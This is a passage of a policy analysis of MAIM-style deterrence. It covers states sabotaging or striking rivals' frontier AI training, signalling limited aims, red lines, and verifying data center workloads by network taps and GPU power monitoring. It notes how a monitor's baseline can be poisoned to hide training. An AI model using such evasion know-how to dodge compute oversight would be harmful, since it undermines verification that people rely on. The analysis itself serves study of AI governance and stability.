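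Better methods could shorten the delay further, because a target that kept improving them while its data halls were under repair might need less compute for the second attempt than for the first. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in models to better algorithms, and thinks progress might accelerate as AI does more of the research, even without much larger training runs. IT之家 also reports that he still considers compute an important basis for AI development.

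### Covert and cyber sabotage

Secretly sabotaging one training run may seem to confine a strike to frontier training, because it kills no one, destroys no buildings and leaves other services, such as banking software, running. If the engineers blame a bug, the government won't know it was attacked and so won't retaliate. States also tolerate hacking more readily than bombing. For an attacker that wants only a few weeks' delay, covert sabotage is probably the option least likely to cause immediate escalation.

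Sabotage can't communicate a limit if the target doesn't notice it. Schelling's armies could agree on a river as a boundary because both sides could see it. A government that doesn't know its training run was sabotaged won't know that the attacker spared the hospitals, and has no reason to slow down. It will repair the supposed bug and try again. Sabotage also can't deter a state, as MAIM intends, unless the state understands why its project failed. An attacker could reveal itself afterwards, but would then give up the secrecy that protected it from retaliation.

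If officials discovered that someone had secretly interfered with the new model, they would also want to know what else that person had reached, a question they would not face after a bombing. The company might run its training and its customer services on the same network, and might have built its current products from models trained on the same machines. Engineers would have to check systems that appeared to be working normally. A defense ministry that used the company's models for image analysis might stop using them until somebody could show that they were sound, which could take longer than repeating the training run.

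Even if the attacker had touched only one file, proving that it had done nothing else would be very hard. The officials would have little reason to believe a claim of limited aims from a government that had hidden the operation for months. They might also blame the wrong country, because advanced AI could imitate another state's coding style and methods, as Wildeford and Delaney warn. If two rivals had reasons to sabotage the project, one might face retaliation for the other's attack.

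A cyberattack would not guarantee a mild response either. Wildeford and Delaney say the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A ruined training run would probably fall far below that level, but a government that feared the attacker also had hidden access to its power grid or military networks might take that threat into account when deciding how to respond.

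Covert sabotage therefore mostly delays the problem. It can reduce the public's losses on the first day, and the government can more easily stay quiet because voters aren't demanding a response. But it becomes dangerous if investigators discover the sabotage during a crisis, when officials have little time to check other systems and strong reasons to assume that the attacker has compromised those too in preparation for war.

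### Whether anyone could deny a rival frontier AI

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks denial by force is unrealistic. In an earlier essay with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, he argued that the threat behind MAIM is not credible. He restates the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He gives no list of targets or estimate of the forces required, so this claim rests on his expert judgment.

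The data on large sites support his sense of scale, at least for lasting denial. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports from Epoch AI's figures that more than 60 of the world's largest AI data centers, running or under construction, have computing power equal to about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27 percent of deployed AI compute. Destroying all of them would leave almost three-quarters of the world's AI compute. Only three of the largest 60 are in China, so an attacker could reach China's biggest known sites with a short target list, but most of the country's compute would be elsewhere.

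Mazarr's figure is too high for a delay of a month or two. A government that knew where an important training run was taking place might stop it by damaging a single site. His objection is therefore stronger against the version of MAIM in which states hold each other back for years than against one in which a state occasionally interrupts a project to force negotiations.

Wildeford and Delaney also argue that strikes would not stop training for long, because companies could rebuild data centers, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. They do not show how quickly any of this could happen. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf resumed work in other regions, but a bank's records are easier to move than a training run that needs 100,000 linked chips. Still, the 29-day example suggests that even a slow move could defeat the attacker's aim for models of around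 10^26 operations. A company that took three months to prepare another site could finish the run about a month later.

Some readers defended MAIM in reply to Wildeford and Delaney. They argue that states already have the military means to monitor and cripple any AI project that needs a vast concentration of compute, which includes all of today's large projects. They suggest drawing a red line at thousands of AI agents carrying out AI research without human help. Such an effort would probably take months, they say, and rivals could notice and disrupt it. They also want states to keep their AI projects vulnerable as the technology changes, implicitly conceding that the present vulnerability may not last.

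Their argument is more persuasive for automated research than for a single training run. Thousands of agents running experiments could occupy much of a leading company's compute for months, and a rival would almost certainly notice. But running these agents is inference, which a company can divide among many sites much more easily than pretraining. It could also replace lost capacity by taking chips away from customers. So automated research, which MAIM's defenders most want to stop, may be the easiest activity to detect but also among the hardest to stop without hitting the computers that serve everyone else.

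Mazarr's own advice would make denial even harder. He wants the United States to conceal, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure and add spare capacity. If both countries did so, an attacker would have to hit more sites to cause the same delay, and would have to add targets whenever the other country opened new ones. By the second or third round of strikes, it would be destroying new data centers across the country while still publicly describing its target as one training run.

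## Testing whether separation, inspection and notice would make a narrow aim believable

No weapon can reliably disable frontier training and spare the rest of a country's computing, but two rivals could make a narrow strike easier to recognise. They could keep training apart from other work, let inspectors check what each site does, or announce which activities would provoke sabotage. Nearly all of this has to be in place before a crisis, and much of it depends on the target's cooperation.

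### Remote sites and separate work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) advise states to build large data centers in remote places, which they connect to the Cold War idea of "city avoidance". A strike on a desert campus would kill fewer people than a strike on a suburban one. That could matter a great deal, because the public reactions Abrahms studied were mostly reactions to deaths. If the remote campus also has its own power plant, an attack on its electricity is less likely to cause the kind of regional blackout that, in the worked example, made a limited aim harder to believe.

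Distance doesn't change what the chips do, however. A campus in Utah can run a New York bank's software, and a strike on the campus would cut off service to the bank's customers as quickly as if the campus were next door.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to distinguish destabilising AI projects from acceptable uses, so that nobody sabotages a data center that only runs consumer services. The strictest rule would reserve a campus for final training runs. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 chips need at least 29 days for a run of 10^26 operations, so a developer that made four such runs a year would use the campus for about 116 days and leave it idle for the other two-thirds. A more practical rule would let the developer fill that time with any kind of research but keep outside customers off the site. A strike would then not disrupt banks and hospitals that day, although the developer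 might later take chips from them to replace what it had lost.

### Why a state might mix them deliberately

Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives a reason to mix AI training with other computing rather than separate it. Limited attacks are hard to deter because the attacker may doubt that its victim would start a major war over one. Mueller notes that a state can make retaliation more believable by placing the assets near civilians, so that a strike on them seems more likely to escalate. He is writing about location, but the same reasoning applies to the chips themselves. If a training run shares its data halls with software used by hospitals and the defense ministry, an attacker can't stop the run without harming something the government would feel bound to avenge.

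Mixing is also cheaper, since a developer can move chips to whatever work pays best that week. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a government mixed uses to deter an attack or a company did so to save money. The law of war discourages some mixing, since defenders should keep military work apart from civilian work where feasible, but it does not prohibit training a commercial model beside a bank's software.

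Separation would protect the hospital if a strike came, but it would also make a strike more tempting because the attacker would have less to lose. A government might still accept separation if it feared a clumsy strike more than a precise one and its rival separated its own training in the same way.

### What an inspection would have to show

Separation helps only if the rival can check it, and Vaynman and Volpe explain in the same collection why states resist such checks. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors checking an AI model's purpose would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the army and industry use it. That could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses, so a state may refuse inspection even when both sides would gain from a limit.

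Vaynman and Volpe propose making AI's military uses recognisable instead of trying to limit AI. They draw on the history of rockets. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos while the space launchers stayed above ground, so observers could tell the two apart. For AI, what they call an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies could require military systems to run on distinct hardware and isolated networks and to carry cryptographic marks. They expect companies to join partly because governments are major customers and could shut them out.

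If the defense ministry's work ran on its own marked hardware elsewhere, a strike on a commercial campus would be less likely to blind the ministry, which would remove one of the strongest grounds for alarm. But frontier training would remain on the civilian side, alongside computing for banks and hospitals. The proposed cartel also works only if being first to AGI would not let a state eliminate its rivals and secret cheating would bring only small or brief gains. MAIM assumes almost the reverse. The cartel would therefore be easiest to set up when states had little reason to attack each other's training.

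For a strike on one site to look selective, inspection records would have to establish four things:

1. The damaged site was doing frontier training and little else.
2. The surviving sites were doing other work.
3. The country had no hidden site doing the same kind of training.
4. Both governments had these findings before the strike.

Ruling out hidden sites is probably the hardest part. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that a rival would need to know that there were no undisclosed AI systems, which might mean tracking large amounts of compute across the whole country. The same knowledge would matter after a strike, because if three other campuses were secretly doing the same training, an attacker that hit only one would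 seem to have chosen it for some reason other than the training.

Ministers in the target state might benefit most from the records, which would let them check within hours whether the damaged campus had been serving the bank or training a model.

A rival could also use an inspection register to choose targets. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) recalls the Cold War lists of airfields and missile silos, and considers it plausible that states will target the data centers that train and run military AI. It adds that some operations might aim to degrade a rival's economy in general. A state asked to declare every large site would worry that the register could be used for either purpose. It might also stop cooperating after the first strike, as Iran did with nuclear inspectors in 2025, which would leave no up-to-date records for judging a second strike.

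### What instruments can detect

Engineers are working on ways to check a data center without reading its secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers devices that tap the network inside a data center and log random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips. Taps between servers are more practical than taps on individual chips, which would be very difficult to install, but they show less, and encryption could hide the contents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway, trusted by both sides, that captures a cluster's traffic for later verification, though a cabinet deciding how to respond to a strike might not have time to wait for the results.

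Measuring a chip's electric current may be a faster way to check what it is running. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the current patterns of the declared work, which was either running a finished model (inference) or sitting idle, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

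At that rate, 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is based on a single alarm, so it is very uncertain. A large training run should set off thousands of monitors at once. Inspectors could look for that pattern, but Kimpson tested only one chip running a small model.

The method also requires that the inspector set the alarm threshold from a recording of declared work that contains no hidden training. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of that recording completely hid one form of disguised training, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson did not test the method against an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade the monitor.

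Even a perfect method for distinguishing training from inference would not show whether the inference was for a bank or the defense ministry. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference, so a data hall doing much of the work on a new model might look like one serving customers.

### Judging progress from outside

Without inspections, a rival must rely on satellites, spies and public statements. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that these would be enough. Chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. Progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. The work is spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying can also provoke the other side, which may suspect that a spy inside its laboratory came to steal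 rather than to watch.

Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing toward superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Washington sabotages the project, and China retaliates. To Beijing, the sabotage would look like an attack on its economy, because it couldn't see that Washington had a narrow aim and had misread the stockpile.

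His best evidence is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised officials of two American administrations in January 2025. A December 2026 disclosure also supports his argument. It showed that most of that year's Claude models took less computing than outsiders had guessed, even though the company that makes them is American and publishes a good deal about itself.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered Arnold and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that in most projections, fully automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to notice and act. This is a fair reply on speed, but it does less to answer the cloud-service example, in which the analysts had time and still misidentified what they saw.

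### Announcing the limits in advance

Under MAIM, rivals are also meant to make their escalation ladders common knowledge. Suppose a government announces that it will disable any site where AI does AI research without human help, and later does so. The target can compare the strike with the announcement, and has some reason to expect the attacks to stop if the research stops.

An attacker with broad aims could easily publish the same modest escalation ladder as cover. Other states would learn more later, from whether the attacker keeps to it. Hitting a target that was not on the ladder would be stronger evidence of a broad campaign than keeping to the ladder would be of a narrow one.

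The threshold itself may be hard to observe. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" because the term means too little, and instead propose fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. But companies are gradually handing research to AI agents, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a laboratory had reached that point, and sensors on its power cables would not settle the disagreement.

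Stating a red line precisely can also weaken deterrence. Mueller points out that an opponent can then safely do anything just short of crossing it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States adopt a detailed, mostly classified internal policy and issue a public statement that is "deliberately less specific". Hendrycks and Khoja also see value in ambiguity. They observe that nobody has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly how it would respond. They write that if other communication fails, an early act of sabotage can show the rival that it has crossed a line.

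Vague warnings may help deter a rival, but they work badly for convincing one that an attack is limited. Almost any strike would fit a vague warning, so the target learns little from it. Sabotage can serve as a message only if the target interprets it correctly, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats states' red lines and the escalatory effect of attacking AI infrastructure as open questions.

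Each small strike on the escalation ladder must also deter the target by suggesting that worse will follow if the project continues, while reassuring it that nothing more will follow if the project stops. The target can believe both only if it knows exactly what counts as stopping and trusts the attacker to accept it.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot rely on a rival's promise not to use superintelligence against them, and that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances. An attacker that has just halted its rival's training while continuing its own is asking for the same kind of trust, so the rival has reason to doubt it. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja's argument ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately.

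The reply also describes a bid for total dominance through superintelligence as the coercive act and sabotage as self-defense, and it predicts that norms will shift as officials grasp the danger. If they did, a target might see sabotage as an expected response to a particular project. But the target country would also have to accept this norm, and the Chinese press reaction to the CNAS report in 2026 suggests that China had not.

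### Which signals a broad attacker would avoid

Patell and Guest explain why many costly signals fail when the prize is very large. Peaceful and aggressive states both want to avoid a preventive war when they are close to a decisive lead. An aggressive state has even more to gain from delaying war, since it plans to use its lead against others. It will therefore make any upfront sacrifice that a peaceful state would make, and wait. Promises that would embarrass a leader who broke them work somewhat better, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries may have little power left to object.

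They are discussing a state that is about to gain powerful AI, not one that has attacked a rival. But stopping the rival's training would move an attacker toward the same position, because its relative lead would grow. The target would have to ask what the attacker meant by the strike and what it would do with the months it had gained, and its plans for that time could change with the next election.

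Some signals are more promising because they would take away what an aggressive state wants. Patell and Guest suggest placing assets in escrow, which a state would forfeit if it broke its commitment. No government has much experience with such an arrangement, and the sum would have to be enormous. The attacker could also stop its own comparable training and let the target's inspectors watch. If it had attacked to get ahead, this would give up the advantage it had gained.

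Warning the operator shortly before a strike might also help distinguish the two kinds of attacker. Many services can move to another region within hours if customers have backups there, but 100,000 linked chips can't be moved that quickly. A warning would therefore undermine an attack meant to cripple services more than one meant to remove training capacity. But it would also give defenders time to prepare, and the public may see it as intimidation. Iran's evacuation notices in March 2026, for example, came with threats against 18 companies.

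The earlier example can show roughly how much each signal might add. After seeing the campus damaged and inference sites spared, the government put the probability of a limited aim at 66 percent. The table starts from that figure and adds one signal at a time, again with invented probabilities.

| Added signal | Probability under the limited aim | Probability under the broad aim | Resulting belief in the limited aim |
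|---|---|---|---|
| A ladder published in advance | 0.9 | 0.8 | 68% |
| A warning to the operator and its customers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 79% |
| The attacker stops its own comparable training under inspection | 0.5 | 0.1 | 91% |

Only the inspected halt raises this government's belief that the aim was narrow above 90 percent, the level that would have kept it from going on alert, but it is also the least likely of the three to happen. Inspectors would have to rule out hidden training in the attacker's country, with all the difficulties of inspection already described. The attacker would also have to let them in just after a strike, when it most feared retaliation.

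The target may not need so much proof. Patell and Guest point out that a real adversary would be unsure whether a decisive lead was possible, whether its rival would get one and whether the rival would abuse it. Given that uncertainty, modest reassurance might be enough to keep the adversary from extreme action. In the example, a belief of 79 percent would not prevent an alert, but the government would still be far from bombing the attacker's power stations.

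### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Other strategists would rather make strikes less tempting than easier to interpret. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. Each would watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its AI infrastructure and society against attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small and uneven steps, so that no single moment would justify a war. He accepts that promises alone would not overcome mistrust, and that leaders who expect a sudden breakthrough might act rashly even if they are mistaken.

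A government could not easily adopt both his pledge never to strike first and MAIM's ladder, which lists occasions for doing so. If it made the pledge and struck first anyway, it would be asking the target to believe what it said about the strike after breaking its word about striking.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, rely less on promises. They want the United States to make its AI sector more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or to slow it. It would reduce what an attacker could hope to gain, making it less likely that anyone would have to interpret a strike.

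Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, argue that a state would confirm its hostile intentions if it hardened its AI projects and refused transparency and talks while rivals were already escalating. Mueller considers most protective measures fairly unthreatening, because a thicker roof or a spare data center gives a state little new ability to attack. They disagree mainly about what the protected project is for. Protecting a project that could produce a decisive weapon removes a rival's last way to stop it, while protecting one that will produce a somewhat better model is closer to ordinary prudence. Mueller acknowledges that a state can't fully protect itself and also reassure rivals by staying vulnerable.

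Dispersal and hardening would also make a later strike less selective. Suppose a developer moves a run from one hall of 100,000 chips to five shared campuses that have 100,000 chips each, and uses 20,000 chips at each campus. An attacker that wanted to cut the run's speed by at least half would have to disable three campuses, destroying 300,000 chips, of which 240,000 were being used for other work. Hardened buildings would require heavier weapons, which would do more damage to the surrounding area.

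Yet the resilience measures that prevent a precise strike could also make a misreading less dangerous. If spare capacity keeps the hospital and the defense ministry running, the government can wait for evidence before it responds.

### Checking a claim of limited aims

No single failure in this list proves a broad aim, because accidents and bad intelligence can cause most of them. Several failures together should count heavily against the claim of a narrow aim, as should any failure the attacker could easily have avoided.

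| Condition | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Before the strike, the attacker objected to a specific activity that the target could identify. | The reason appears only afterwards, or keeps changing. |
| The damaged site was mainly doing that activity. | Banks, hospitals or ministries lose services on the first day. |
| The attacker could have hit other valuable sites and chose not to. | It missed them, could not reach them or hits them later. |
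| The target can still see and communicate. | Warning, intelligence or command systems stop working. |
| The attacker accepts a similar limit on its own training. | Its own training continues or speeds up. |
| The attacker's officials agree on what would end the attacks. | One of them talks about keeping a lead, or the demands grow. |
| The target's ministers learn of the restraint before they respond. | The evidence stays secret or arrives after they have retaliated. |
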